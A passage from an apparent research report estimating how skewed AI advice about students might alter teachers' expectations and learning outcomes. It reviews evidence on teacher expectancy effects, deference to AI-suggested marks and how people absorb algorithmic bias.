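The pattern by grade fits the acquaintance explanation fairly well. Among the early predictions, the effect was 0.31 in grades 1 and 2, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. Raudenbush suggests that by third grade children have a reputation in the school, so a new teacher has heard about them before the school year starts. The grade 7 teachers worked in junior high schools and had little or no contact with the children's elementary teachers. If the effect were larger in grades 1 and 2 only because younger children are more impressionable, it should not have returned in grade 7. However, only three comparisons were at grade 7,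 including Carter's.

Showing teachers a risk score next to grades and past ratings, with the head's endorsement, is closer to Carter's and Maxwell's methods than to an unexplained list given in spring. But the experiments were designed to raise expectations, so they can't show how teachers respond to negative predictions.

### Diagnostic labels

Experiments on diagnostic labels test how negative information about a child affects people's evaluations. They work like the vignette tests of AI models, but with people as the judges. Researchers describe the same child to every participant, tell only some that the child has a diagnosis such as a learning disability, and compare the evaluations.

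A 2023 meta-analysis combined 60 of these experiments, published between 1962 and 2021, with 8,295 participants and 284 results. On average, the label lowered evaluations by 0.42 SD (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.56). Academic judgments, such as how well the child would do in future, fell by 0.62 SD, and judgments of behaviour fell by 0.45 SD. Labels did not significantly reduce the adults' willingness to work with the child or their confidence that they could.

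Evaluations fell by 1.26 SD when participants had only the label, but by 0.37 SD when they also had a written description and 0.42 SD when they also had a video. The difference between labels alone and written descriptions depends partly on a few extreme results, and was no longer significant when the analysts excluded the ten most extreme. More information about a student also reduced the differences in AI ratings.

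Expertise made no detectable difference to the drop, which was 0.42 SD among teachers and 0.38 SD among non-teachers. Special-education teachers showed a similar drop, but only 11 results came from them alone. Effects were smaller in more recent experiments, falling by about 0.16 SD per decade. Two statistical tests suggested publication bias, but a third method did not. Leaving out the ten extreme results reduced the overall effect to 0.34 SD.

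These figures are not estimates of *w*, because uptake is a share of the difference in advice, and nobody knows how large a difference the words "learning disability" amount to. A diagnosis is also real evidence about a child, so a careful reader of a short description should change her view somewhat. Like Raudenbush's teachers at week zero, the participants had never taught the child. The experiments do establish that professional experience offers little protection against a label's influence in those circumstances.

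### Following advice and believing it

AI experiments mostly measure whether people follow a recommendation, which is different from whether they come to believe it. A tired teacher may accept a tool's mark of 5 for Maya's essay and still think that she writes well. Another may overrule the mark but expect less of her afterwards.

Following advice can harm a student even when the teacher's beliefs about her don't change. If a teacher copies a support plan that leaves out tutoring, the student misses the tutoring whatever the teacher thinks of her. This harm does not work through the teacher's expectations, so *w* does not include it.

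### Teachers and AI-suggested marks

The best direct test on teachers comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers each reviewed a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five parts were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers also randomised whether the suggestion was attributed to an AI system or a colleague.

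| Fair mark | Supposed source of the 5 | Average distance from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| 2 | AI | 1.81 | 60% |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |

About half of the error remained in every version, even though a checklist revealed the answer. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points when the suggestion was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too lenient.

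Teachers in the experiment deferred more to a harsh AI than to an equally harsh colleague. The table does not support the broader conclusion that teachers adopt an AI's low assessments more readily than its high ones, since more of the lenient error remained than of the harsh one.

The shares are only a rough measure of how much weight teachers gave the suggestion. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the distance may reflect how teachers mark anyway, for example by giving credit for effort. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a registered trial planned for about 1,500 teachers, includes such a control group, but its registry entry has no results.

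Most of the Greek teachers were wary of AI marking. On a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0 and their view of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.3. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said this distrust had not made them more vigilant. The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between these groups and their counterparts are uncertain.

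The paper's explanation for the extra deference is less convincing. In its statistical model, most of the effect comes from teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague. But the paper reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

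None of the teachers knew the student, and Goulas and colleagues did not ask the teachers what they now expected of the student. A second registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, comes closer to measuring expectations. It varies the name on a handwritten script and gives some teachers an AI assistant with consistently "fair" or "harsh" guidance, to test whether the assistant changes teachers' perceptions and bias as well as their marks.

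Knowing the student may change how a teacher treats such advice. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a teacher who used AI to analyse students' marks question by question and colour-code them red, amber and green. He said he would not let a forecast from those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the analysis could not account for the illness. Jose and Cody's teachers said the same. The hospital case is an easy one, because the teacher knew a specific fact that the tool had missed, and teachers seldom have such an obvious reason to overrule a biased recommendation.

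### Do teachers ignore their dashboards?

The NC State press release *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly* (2026) reports that teachers using AI tutoring software keep returning to similar groups of students instead of checking in with everyone. That might suggest they disregard the software's advice.

The paper behind the release, *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. It covers 339 students in 14 US maths classes that used MATHia, a tutoring program whose live dashboard let teachers record whom they had helped. The researchers chose classes whose teachers recorded help relatively often. Even so, the teachers recorded help in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions. Students who had never been helped before received help in 2.6% of sessions, compared with 6.8% for those who had.

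In a model that adjusted for idleness and class size, earlier help raised the odds of further help by 32%. The odds were 2.7 times as high for students who were idle in the current session, meaning they did nothing in the software for at least two minutes. The teachers' help was therefore related to what students were doing, although the logs don't record whether a teacher noticed an idle student on the dashboard or across the room. Help may also have caused some of the idleness, since a student who is talking to the teacher may not touch the software for two minutes.

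Students who were idle in one session got slightly less help in the next, while students who had been helped tended to be helped again. The teachers seem to have relied more on their own history with a student than on the software's record of the last lesson. In the study's interviews, however, teachers said they tried to spread their attention fairly and avoid spending too long on the same students. Teachers' accounts of their practice are a poor guide to it, as with the Greek teachers' distrust of AI.

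An idle alert is a weak test of whether teachers adopt outside predictions, because it disappears within minutes and implies little about what a student can achieve, whereas a risk score can stay next to a student's name all year. Jin and colleagues also cite classroom research in which dashboards led teachers to spread their feedback more evenly across students, and other research in which teachers varied widely in how they used dashboards. Average uptake may therefore combine teachers who hardly look at a tool with others who rely on it heavily.

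### Learning a bias from an AI

Some laboratory experiments distinguish following an AI's advice from believing it. They ask people to judge new cases before seeing the AI's answer, or after the AI has been removed, so any bias in those judgments is one that people now hold themselves.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were more sad, but the AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and could then switch. When the AI disagreed, people switched in 33% of cases, compared with 11% for people who saw another person's answers.

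Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer, also changed. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% before the interaction to an average of 56.3% during it, and reached 61.4% in the last block. The average rise was about 40% of the AI's 15-point bias, and the rise by the last block was about three-quarters of it.

People absorbed much less of an algorithm's bias in a second task, in which they estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. This algorithm overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average. After 30 rounds, people's own estimates had shifted by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. In a longer follow-up, their bias reached 5 points, or 20% of the algorithm's. An exaggeration of 25 points may be easier to notice than a bias in yes-or-no answers. If so, the faces task is the better analogy for slightly skewed advice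 that otherwise looks sensible.

People were poor at noticing the influence. They reported that an accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social belief. They asked people which of six individuals was most likely to be a financial manager, then showed them images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose white men more often, but people who saw abstract patterns instead did not. This suggests that a teacher who reads many skewed drafts might also change her view of a whole group, including students she has never asked the tool about.

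People can also retain a bias they learned from an AI after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis kept making the same errors as the AI after it stopped advising them. The same researchers tested a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples by their predominant colour, and the AI was always wrong about one kind of sample.

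| What students learned about the AI beforehand | Errors on those samples, with AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

On equally difficult samples that the AI classified correctly, students without a warning made errors only 5% of the time with the AI and 3% after it was switched off. Subtracting these rates from their error rates on the samples it misclassified leaves about 24 points of extra error with the AI and 16 points without it, so roughly two-thirds of the influence persisted. The warning significantly reduced errors while the AI was giving advice, but the differences after it was switched off could be due to chance. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

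Brookings, a US research institute, describes a large experiment in which people screened résumés using racially biased AI models. The participants could not adequately recognise or correct the bias in their own decisions.

These experiments involved strangers, pictures and invented cases, and they measured learned bias within a single session. A teacher sees a student's work every week, which gives her a chance to correct a mistaken impression. She may also see the AI's advice every week, and no study has measured which influences her more over a school year.

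### A range for uptake

No experiment has measured *w* directly by giving teachers skewed AI advice about students they teach and then asking what they expect of them, so the range has to come from related evidence. In the laboratory, people learned 8% to 20% of the AI's bias in the dot task, about 16% in the tissue task and about 40% in the faces task. About half of a bad mark survived among Greek teachers, which is a reasonable ceiling because they did not know the student and accepting a mark requires no change of belief. At the low end, late predictions in Raudenbush's experiments had no measurable effect.

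A defensible range for uptake over a school year is 0.1 to 0.4, with 0.2 as a working value. If a tool's advice about two otherwise similar groups differs by 0.2 SD, an uptake of 0.2 would add 0.04 SD to the difference in the teacher's expectations of them. Some situations may fall outside this range.

| Situation | Plausible uptake |
|---|---|
| A single prediction about a student the teacher has taught for months | 0 to 0.1 |
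| Regular advice about students she knows | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Advice that arrives before she has met the student | 0.3 to 0.5 |

These are judgments, and the middle row is the least certain because it depends on how much repeated advice sways a teacher who sees the student every day. The best-supported finding is that teachers adopt predictions less when they already know the student, so the timing of advice is also a design choice. Teachers are probably more likely to adopt a prediction when a principal endorses it or when it agrees with other records.

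The quality of advice also affects how much weight people give it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical images, participants made an estimate alone and then another with an AI prediction. The prediction had a weight of 0.74 in the final estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. People can thus partly tell good advice from bad, but they still give bad advice considerable weight. Skew is harder to detect, because a teacher usually sees advice about one student and cannot compare it with what the tool would have written if the same student belonged to another group.

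Professionals who have their own information may give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did this and also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. A teacher could easily do the same with a risk score. If she has already lowered her expectations because of a student's poor grades, and the score is based on those grades, she may count the same evidence twice. Any bias in the score then adds to her own instead of replacing part of it.

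## How a teacher's expectation changes learning, and by how much

A teacher's belief about a student can affect learning only if it changes something in the classroom. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal, who had run the Oak School experiment, proposed four things it might change. Climate is the warmth and respect the teacher shows the student. Input is the amount and difficulty of the material he teaches her. Output is the opportunity he gives her to answer questions and take part. Feedback is how he responds to her work.

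If Maya's teacher underrates her, he might be a little colder to her, give her easier fraction problems than her neighbour gets, stop calling on her in discussions, and praise a half-finished answer instead of asking her to finish it.

### Four routes from expectation to learning

Harris and Rosenthal tested this model in a 1985 meta-analysis of 31 kinds of teacher behaviour. They calculated how strongly each behaviour correlated with teachers' expectations and with students' outcomes. For each of the four routes, the table gives the average of each correlation, the product of the two averages, and the AI functions most likely to affect that route.

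| Route | Expectation and behaviour (*r*) | Behaviour and outcome (*r*) | Product | Related AI functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 | Risk flags, behaviour plans |
| Input | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Placement advice, worksheets set at different levels, support plans |
| Output | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Dashboards that suggest which students need attention |
| Feedback | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Draft comments, suggested marks |

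If both correlations were causal, their product would be the effect, in SDs, of a one-SD difference in expectation on the student's results by that route. The four products add up to about 0.2, but that total is unreliable because the routes overlap. A teacher who is warm to a student probably calls on her more too. Harris and Rosenthal also included studies that did not control for students' actual achievement. Teachers who give harder problems to students who are already ahead would produce the same correlations even if their expectations were accurate.

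Comparing the routes is more useful than looking at the total. Input and climate have much larger products than feedback. Behaviours within a route also differ. Encouragement correlated at 0.41 with student outcomes, but praise at only 0.12. The extra praise that AI tools gave some groups of students is therefore unlikely to make up for less demanding work.

AI tools can affect input most, because placement advice and support plans help determine what a student is taught. Climate depends on the teacher, so a risk flag can make him smile at Maya less often only if he believes it, or at least remembers it when he speaks to her.

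Recent research supports the climate route. Boer, Hornstra and colleagues surveyed 72 teachers and 586 of their students in grades 3 to 5 for *Teacher expectations* (2025). Teachers reported poorer relationships with students they expected less from, and gave them fewer choices, even when achievement was equal. They also reported giving these students more help and guidance, which complicates the idea that teachers simply neglect students they underrate.

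Elisha Babad, an Israeli psychologist, found a similar mixture in an experiment described in *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025). He filmed teachers with one student they considered promising and one they considered weak. The teachers taught the weak student more actively, but judges who watched short clips saw more negative feeling towards that student, mainly in the teacher's face. The extra help might offset some of the harm from this negative feeling, or the student might take it as a sign that the teacher thinks she can't manage alone.

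### A year with German first-graders

Few studies have measured teachers' expectations, their behaviour and their students' later achievement together. Sarah Gentrup and three colleagues did so in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2020), which shares its main title with Hill and Jones's 2021 paper. They followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 classes in Germany through the 2013–14 school year. Between the third and seventh weeks, teachers rated how well they expected each child to do by the end of the year, compared with classmates. The children took tests of early language skills, maths, reasoning and working memory that autumn. In the middle of the year, they answered questions about their effort and enjoyment of learning.

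The researchers used these results to predict the teacher's rating of each child, and defined the inaccuracy as the actual rating minus the predicted one. If a teacher rates a child 2 out of 5, while children with the same test results and motivation usually get a 3, the inaccuracy is −1. Children's test results and motivation explained about 35% of the variation in ratings, so about 65% counted as inaccuracy.

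| Effect on the year-end score, in SDs | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Each SD of inaccuracy | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Inaccurately high expectation, compared with accurate | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Inaccurately low expectation, compared with accurate | −0.42 | −0.10 (not significant) |

An expectation counted as inaccurately high or low if it differed from the prediction by more than one standard deviation of inaccuracy. About 15% of children fell into each category, slightly more in German than in maths.

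The first row must be adjusted slightly to estimate the effect per unit of expectation (*e*). Inaccuracies varied less than ratings. In German, one SD was 0.79 points for inaccuracies and 0.97 points for ratings. Uptake concerns the teacher's whole expectation, so the right unit is the SD of the ratings, which gives effects of about 0.26 for reading and 0.11 for maths.

Gentrup and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in reading because judging reading leaves more room for interpretation, and because few children can read when they start school, so teachers may have more influence on how fast they progress. The effect may also look larger because the statistical controls worked less well for reading. Without the teacher's expectations, the researchers' model explained 57% of the variation in year-end maths scores but only 26% in reading. Early reading scores predicted almost nothing,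 because most of the children could not yet read.

This matters because a teacher may know something the tests missed. If she notices in September that a boy is learning letters quickly, her high expectation of him is accurate, but the model counts it as inaccurate. Gentrup and colleagues argue that teachers had seen too little of the children for this to matter much. But teachers in the Pygmalion experiments seem to have formed firm views within two weeks, so the maths figure is more trustworthy than the reading figure.

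The study could also underestimate the effect of teachers' expectations, because the children answered the questions about motivation after several months of teaching. If a teacher's low expectations had already discouraged a child by then, controlling for motivation would remove part of that effect.

### Why feedback did not explain the effect

To see how expectations reached the children, the researchers filmed two to four lessons in each of 19 classes, with 354 children in total. A child received individual feedback 23 times on average in these lessons, about two-thirds of it about schoolwork rather than behaviour. Children whom the teacher overrated got a slightly higher share of comments about their work, and slightly more of those comments were positive. They did not get more advice when they made a mistake, and if anything, teachers gave more advice to the children they underrated.

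These differences in feedback explained almost none of the effect on achievement. In maths, one SD of inaccuracy was associated with 0.10 SD more positive feedback, and each SD of positive feedback was associated with 0.08 SD higher achievement. Multiplying the two gives an effect through feedback of less than 0.01 SD. In reading, none of the measured features of feedback predicted achievement.

The study covered only 19 teachers and a few lessons each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The coders recorded whether a comment was positive, but not whether it was the right response to what the child had said. Still, the result agrees with Harris and Rosenthal's low figure for feedback. If expectations did affect these children's learning, they probably did so mainly through climate, input or output.

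Gentrup and colleagues cite a study by Ready and Chu in which ability grouping, one kind of input, explained only a small part of the effect of expectations on young children's literacy. Researchers know more about whether expectations affect learning than about how they do so.

### When AI output reaches students directly

Copied support plans and AI-written exercises can affect students regardless of what their teacher thinks of them. Suppose a teacher asks a tool for reading exercises for 28 students and sends them out without reading them. One boy gets shorter texts with fewer questions because his profile lists him as an English learner.

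The effect of this direct route depends on how often teachers pass on AI output without correcting it, and on how much the output differs in what it teaches. A teacher who knows her students well may dismiss a doubtful risk score but still pass on a biased worksheet.

The direct route can be hard to detect in research on expectations. If the boy falls behind because of the easier exercises, his teacher will notice by spring and expect less of him, and her expectation will be accurate. A researcher who measured her expectation in spring and controlled for his current reading level would find no expectancy effect, even though the tool had caused him to fall behind.

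No study has measured the size of the direct route's effect. The weak results for feedback mostly concern whether comments are positive or negative, so they don't show that biased comments do little harm. The instruction in a comment can matter much more. Gentrup and colleagues cite a synthesis by the education researcher John Hattie in which high-quality feedback had an average effect of 0.73 SD.

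Differences in teaching could matter even more. In Hardy's test of Khanmigo, the White student's plans included small-group or one-to-one teaching 53 percentage points more often than the Black student's. If teachers followed the plans and a year of such teaching raised achievement by 0.2 SD, the average difference would be 0.53 × 0.2, or about 0.11 SD. If *e* is 0.15, a teacher's expectations of the two students would have to differ by about 0.7 SD to have the same effect. The 0.2 is an assumption and Hardy's inputs were deliberately poor, but the calculation shows that the direct effect of different teaching could be more than a minor addition to the effect of expectations.

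### Estimates from experiments and classrooms

In 1978, Rosenthal and Rubin published the largest early synthesis of expectancy research, combining 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another. According to Jussim, they found an average correlation of about 0.30, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.63. Only about a third of the studies had found a significant effect, much as with the Pygmalion replications, but defenders pointed out that chance alone would have produced significant effects in only about one study in twenty.

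The average is a poor guide to what happens in schools because it also covers studies of expectancy effects in laboratories, workplaces and job training. Raudenbush describes a meta-analysis by Smith that focused on teachers' expectations, in which the average effect was 0.38 SD for achievement (78 estimates) and 0.16 SD for IQ (22 estimates). Raudenbush's own average for IQ was even lower. The larger effect on achievement makes sense, since a teacher who skips fractions affects scores on a fractions test more directly than scores on a test of general reasoning.

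These averages can't serve as *e*, because few experimenters measured how far the false information changed teachers' expectations. If Smith's 0.38 resulted from a one-SD change in expectations, *e* would be 0.38, but if the change was two SDs, *e* would be 0.19.

Studies of expectations that teachers form themselves avoid this problem because researchers measure the expectation directly. The typical coefficients of 0.1 to 0.2 come from these studies. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), Jussim and Harber review 35 years of research and conclude that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are usually small. They also conclude that expectations may predict achievement more because they are accurate than because they influence it.

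Teachers' accuracy can account for most of a strong correlation between their expectations and students' later scores. Suppose that expectations in September correlate at 0.6 with test scores in June, but after researchers control for earlier achievement and motivation, a one-SD difference in expectation predicts a difference of only 0.15 SD in scores. That quarter of the original relationship may be an expectancy effect, and the teachers' accuracy explains the rest.

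Teachers' expectations are more strongly related to grades than to standardised test scores. Jussim attributes about half of the link between early expectations and later grades to perceptual bias and self-fulfilling prophecy combined, and a quarter to a third of the link between early expectations and achievement. An AI system that learns from grades will therefore pick up more of a teacher's mistaken expectations than one that learns from externally marked tests.

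### When two teachers disagree about the same student

Classroom studies can overstate the effect of a teacher's expectations if they don't control for what the teacher knows about the student. For example, if she knows that a student has begun to work harder and the researchers do not, her accurate forecast will look like influence. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018) addressed this problem in *Teacher Expectations Matter* by comparing two teachers' opinions of the same student.

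The researchers used a national survey of US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. For each of 6,060 students, a maths teacher and an English teacher said how far they thought the student would go in education. The two disagreed about whether the student would complete a four-year college degree in slightly more than 20% of cases. If both teachers know that a student is bright and hardworking, the English teacher's answer should reflect that. The researchers can use this answer to account for what both teachers know, then test whether students did better when the maths teacher was more optimistic than the English teacher's answer would suggest.

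Papageorge and colleagues found that a student was about 14 percentage points more likely to complete college if one teacher expected it than if that teacher did not, after controlling for earlier grades, test scores, family background and school. The estimates for the maths and English teachers were nearly the same. It is unrealistic for a teacher to go from being certain that a student won't complete college to being certain that they will, so the researchers also considered a teacher who becomes 10 to 20 percentage points more confident. That would raise the student's chance of completing college by 1.4 to 2.8 points, from an average of 45%.

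This result converts roughly into the unit used for *e*. Teachers expected 64% of students to complete college, so their yes-or-no answers had an SD of 0.48, and actual completion had an SD of 0.50. An effect of 0.14 is therefore about 0.14 SD of completion per SD of expectation, which is in the middle of the range from other classroom studies. College completion isn't the same as achievement, but the agreement is encouraging because the method is so different from theirs.

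Students whose tenth-grade teachers expected more of them also spent more time on homework two years later, had higher grades and had higher expectations of themselves. This makes it less likely that better college references from optimistic teachers are the whole explanation. The method still cannot rule out that one teacher knew something true about the student that the other did not. If that was often why teachers disagreed, the estimate is too high.

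Hill and Jones, using different data, also found an effect of expectations on test scores.

The first estimate from the tenth-grade results measures the effect of changing one teacher's expectation while the other's stays the same. An AI risk score, however, may reach all of a student's teachers at once and push their expectations in the same direction. In the researchers' model, the two teachers' effects add up, so changing both expectations has about twice the effect of changing one.

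Accurate advice could also do harm by correcting teachers' optimism. Teachers expected 64% of the students to complete college, but only 45% did. White teachers were less overoptimistic about Black students than about white students, which made their expectations of Black students more accurate but put those students at a disadvantage. A risk score that made teachers more realistic about everyone could lower achievement even if it were not skewed. If teachers consulted it mostly for students they were worried about, it would lower expectations for those students in particular.

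### Expectations that students can see

Students may respond to what they think their teacher believes. A recent study of 16,176 students measured this by asking each student's classmates how much their teacher seemed to believe in students' potential. Using classmates' answers makes the measure less likely to be skewed by students who assume the teacher believes in them because they are doing well. Students made larger gains in maths when their classmates thought the teacher believed in students' potential, partly because they were less likely to dismiss schoolwork as unimportant. The effects were about as large as those of well-known influences such as teaching quality.

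The researchers checked the result in 188 class sections where schools had assigned teachers at random, so that teachers with high expectations could not have been given better students. They also found that students of colour felt that their teachers believed less in their potential.

This is good evidence that what a teacher conveys to students affects learning, but it does not estimate *e* separately, because a teacher who conveys belief in students may also explain things better. The measure also reflects how the teacher comes across to a whole class, whereas skewed advice would change her view of particular students. The evidence does suggest that a risk score could affect students who never see it, through their teacher's manner.

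### Why some published effects are much larger

Some widely quoted figures for teacher expectations are several times larger than these estimates. Many come from Hattie, who ranks influences on learning by their average effect. *Hattie's Meta-analysis by rank order*, a list from a 2012 book, gives teacher expectations an effect of 0.43. Rubie-Davies and Hattie report that the average across nine meta-analyses had reached 0.58 by 2023. For comparison, a coefficient of 0.15, treated as a correlation, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.30.

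Missing controls may explain part of the difference. Gentrup and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Wang, Rubie-Davies and Meissel, which found that about 40% of expectancy-effect studies from the previous 30 years did not account for students' actual characteristics. Such studies count a teacher's accurate forecasts as part of her influence. Other studies measured expectations only after teachers had taught the students for months. By then, an expectancy effect could already have changed students' achievement, and controlling for that achievement would hide the effect.

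Visible Learning's *Hattie Ranking* gives an even larger figure, a *d* of 1.62, for "teacher estimates of achievement", which it lists separately from teacher expectations. In meta-analyses, teachers' judgments have a correlation of 0.63 with students' actual achievement, meaning that the two share about 40% of their variation. The standard formula converts that correlation into a *d* of 1.62. If the figure comes from this conversion, it measures how well teachers can judge what students know, not whether their judgments change it. K-12 Dive, an education news site, nevertheless reported the figure alongside research on teachers' low expectations of Black and low-income students.

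Rubie-Davies and Hattie summarise three research programmes, which compared teachers who do and do not accept stereotypes, teachers who treat high and low achievers very differently or similarly, and teachers with high or low expectations of their whole class. The average differences between the types of teacher were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.87. These averages combine differences in teachers' behaviour and beliefs with differences in students' achievement, so they don't measure effects on learning alone. For example, one of the largest effects in the research on stereotypes, 1.97, concerns how far biased teachers' dogmatism showed in their manner. In the research on whole-class expectations, an effect of 1.06 is the difference in how positively high- and low-expectation teachers viewed their students' homes.

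Many of the samples were also small and chosen from the extremes. Babad's experiment with the promising and weak students involved seven unbiased and 14 biased teachers, selected from 123. One of Rubie-Davies's early studies found a difference of 0.97 SD in reading progress between the classes of six high-expectation teachers and three low-expectation teachers. The high-expectation teachers' students started lower, rising from 3.25 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale, while the others went from 4.20 to 4.28.

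That comparison may exaggerate the effect. The researchers classified teachers by comparing their expectations with students' scores at the start of the year. If a class happened to do badly on the first test, its teacher's expectations would look high, and its scores would tend to rise on the next test anyway.

A later study of 31 teachers and 692 students found a much smaller difference. The gap in reading scores between classes with high-expectation and low-expectation teachers grew by 0.29 SD, from 0.07 SD at the start of the year to 0.36 SD at the end. The teachers' expectations were more than half an SD above or below their students' starting achievement, so the two groups of teachers were at least one SD apart. The effect was therefore no more than about 0.3 SD for each SD of expectation, even if expectations caused the whole increase.

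The way high-expectation teachers taught probably did matter. In the early research, they explained new ideas for longer, asked more open questions and gave more useful feedback. Training teachers in these practices improved students' maths results in one experiment, which suggests that the practices work. The experiment does not show how much a student would gain if her teacher expected more of her but taught in the same way.

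No meta-analysis since 2023 appears to have newly estimated how teachers' expectations of individual students affect achievement. The 2025 review by Rubie-Davies and Hattie compares types of teachers, so it does not replace the older estimates.

### Are stigmatised students affected more?

According to Jussim, some of the largest expectancy effects on record occurred among African American students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. If these students are generally more susceptible to teachers' expectations, biased recommendations would do the most harm to the groups they are most likely to underrate. A student whose family cannot tell her whether college is realistic may rely more on a teacher's opinion.

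The evidence that teachers' expectations affect students from stigmatised groups more strongly is suggestive at best. When researchers examine many groups, the largest effects they find tend to be overestimates. Jussim and Harber say only that powerful effects "may selectively occur" among stigmatised groups. Papageorge and colleagues found effects of similar size for Black and white students, although their estimate for Black students was less precise.

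Differences between classrooms may explain some of what looks like susceptibility. Rubie-Davies and Hattie describe McKown and Weinstein's study of 561 students in grades 1, 3 and 5. In classes where students said the teacher treated high and low achievers very differently, the effect of expectations on year-end achievement was 0.37 in reading and 0.40 in maths. In classes with little differential treatment, it was close to zero in both subjects. Babad likewise concluded that expectancy effects occurred only in the classes of highly biased teachers.

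These results suggest that a teacher's mistaken belief does little harm if she gives everyone similar work and similar chances to take part. Weinstein found that teachers who differentiated strongly gave high and low achievers very different curricula. An AI tool that makes it easy to set a different worksheet for each student could lead more teachers to do the same, and so increase the effect of any inaccurate expectation, though no one appears to have tested this.

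Higher susceptibility in one group would widen a gap only moderately. Suppose skewed advice lowers a teacher's expectation of low-income students by 0.05 SD and raises her expectation of affluent students by the same amount. If *e* is 0.15 for both groups, the gap in achievement after a year is 0.015 SD. If *e* is 0.30 for low-income students and 0.15 for affluent students, the gap is 0.0225 SD.

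### Do high expectations help more than low ones harm?

Jussim and Harber wrote in 2005 that it was unclear whether self-fulfilling prophecies generally do more harm than good. In 2007, Jussim wrote that the best evidence showed high expectations help students more than low ones harm them. These are slightly different questions, because the overall balance also depends on how many students teachers overrate or underrate.

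The German results don't establish whether high or low expectations have the larger effect. In maths, only high expectations had a significant effect. In reading, low expectations had the larger effect, with a loss of 0.42 SD compared with a gain of 0.25 SD from high expectations. But a rough calculation from the published figures puts this difference at only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The difference in maths is even smaller.

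Experiments can't settle whether low expectations harm students as much as high expectations help them, because almost all of them tried to raise expectations. Persuading teachers that randomly chosen children will fail would be hard to justify. It therefore makes sense to assume that high and low expectations have equal and opposite effects. This assumption matters little for estimating the gap between two groups when a tool's advice raises expectations of one group and lowers expectations of the other. It matters more when the tool underrates one group and rates the other accurately, because the whole gap then comes from the harm done by low expectations.

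### How large *e* is likely to be

The estimates that control best for students' earlier achievement fall fairly close together.

| Evidence | SDs of outcome for each SD of expectation |
|---|---|
| Typical classroom studies, according to Jussim | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| German first-graders, maths | 0.11 |
| German first-graders, reading | 0.26 |
| US tenth-graders, college completion | about 0.14 |

A value of 0.15 for *e* fits this evidence, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.25. At 0.15, a student whose teacher underrates her by half an SD would finish the year about 0.08 SD lower than she otherwise would have, or roughly one point on a test with an SD of 15.

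The low end of the range allows for the possibility that more than half of a typical coefficient reflects things teachers knew but researchers didn't measure. The high end covers young children learning to read and classes in which the teacher treats students very differently from one another. McKown and Weinstein's results suggest that *e* could reach 0.4 in some of those classes and be near zero in others.

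All of these estimates concern expectations that teachers formed themselves. An expectation that comes from an AI tool might have less effect if the teacher holds it less firmly, or more if the tool also supplies an easier worksheet to match a low expectation.

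## Whether expectancy effects fade or build up over the years

The fourth premise of the loop is that the effect of a mistaken expectation lasts from one year to the next. If the expectation lowers a student's test score by a point in June, it does little harm if she has made up the point by the following June. The effect's persistence (*p*) could be anywhere from zero to one, and there are good arguments for both ends of that range.

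### The case for each side

Jussim (2007), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the fear that expectancy effects build up. If teachers' expectations raised the IQ of favoured students by three points a year and lowered the IQ of others by the same amount, two students who started with the same IQ would be six points apart after one year and 36 points apart after six.

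Expectancy effects could build up over the years for several reasons. A student who missed fractions will find algebra harder. Stereotypes are widely shared, so her next teacher may underrate her too. Teachers can also hold on to a mistaken belief despite evidence against it. *Adjusting expectations or maintaining first impressions?* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Wang, 2021) reviews research in which people attribute an expected result to the person's character and an unexpected one to luck.

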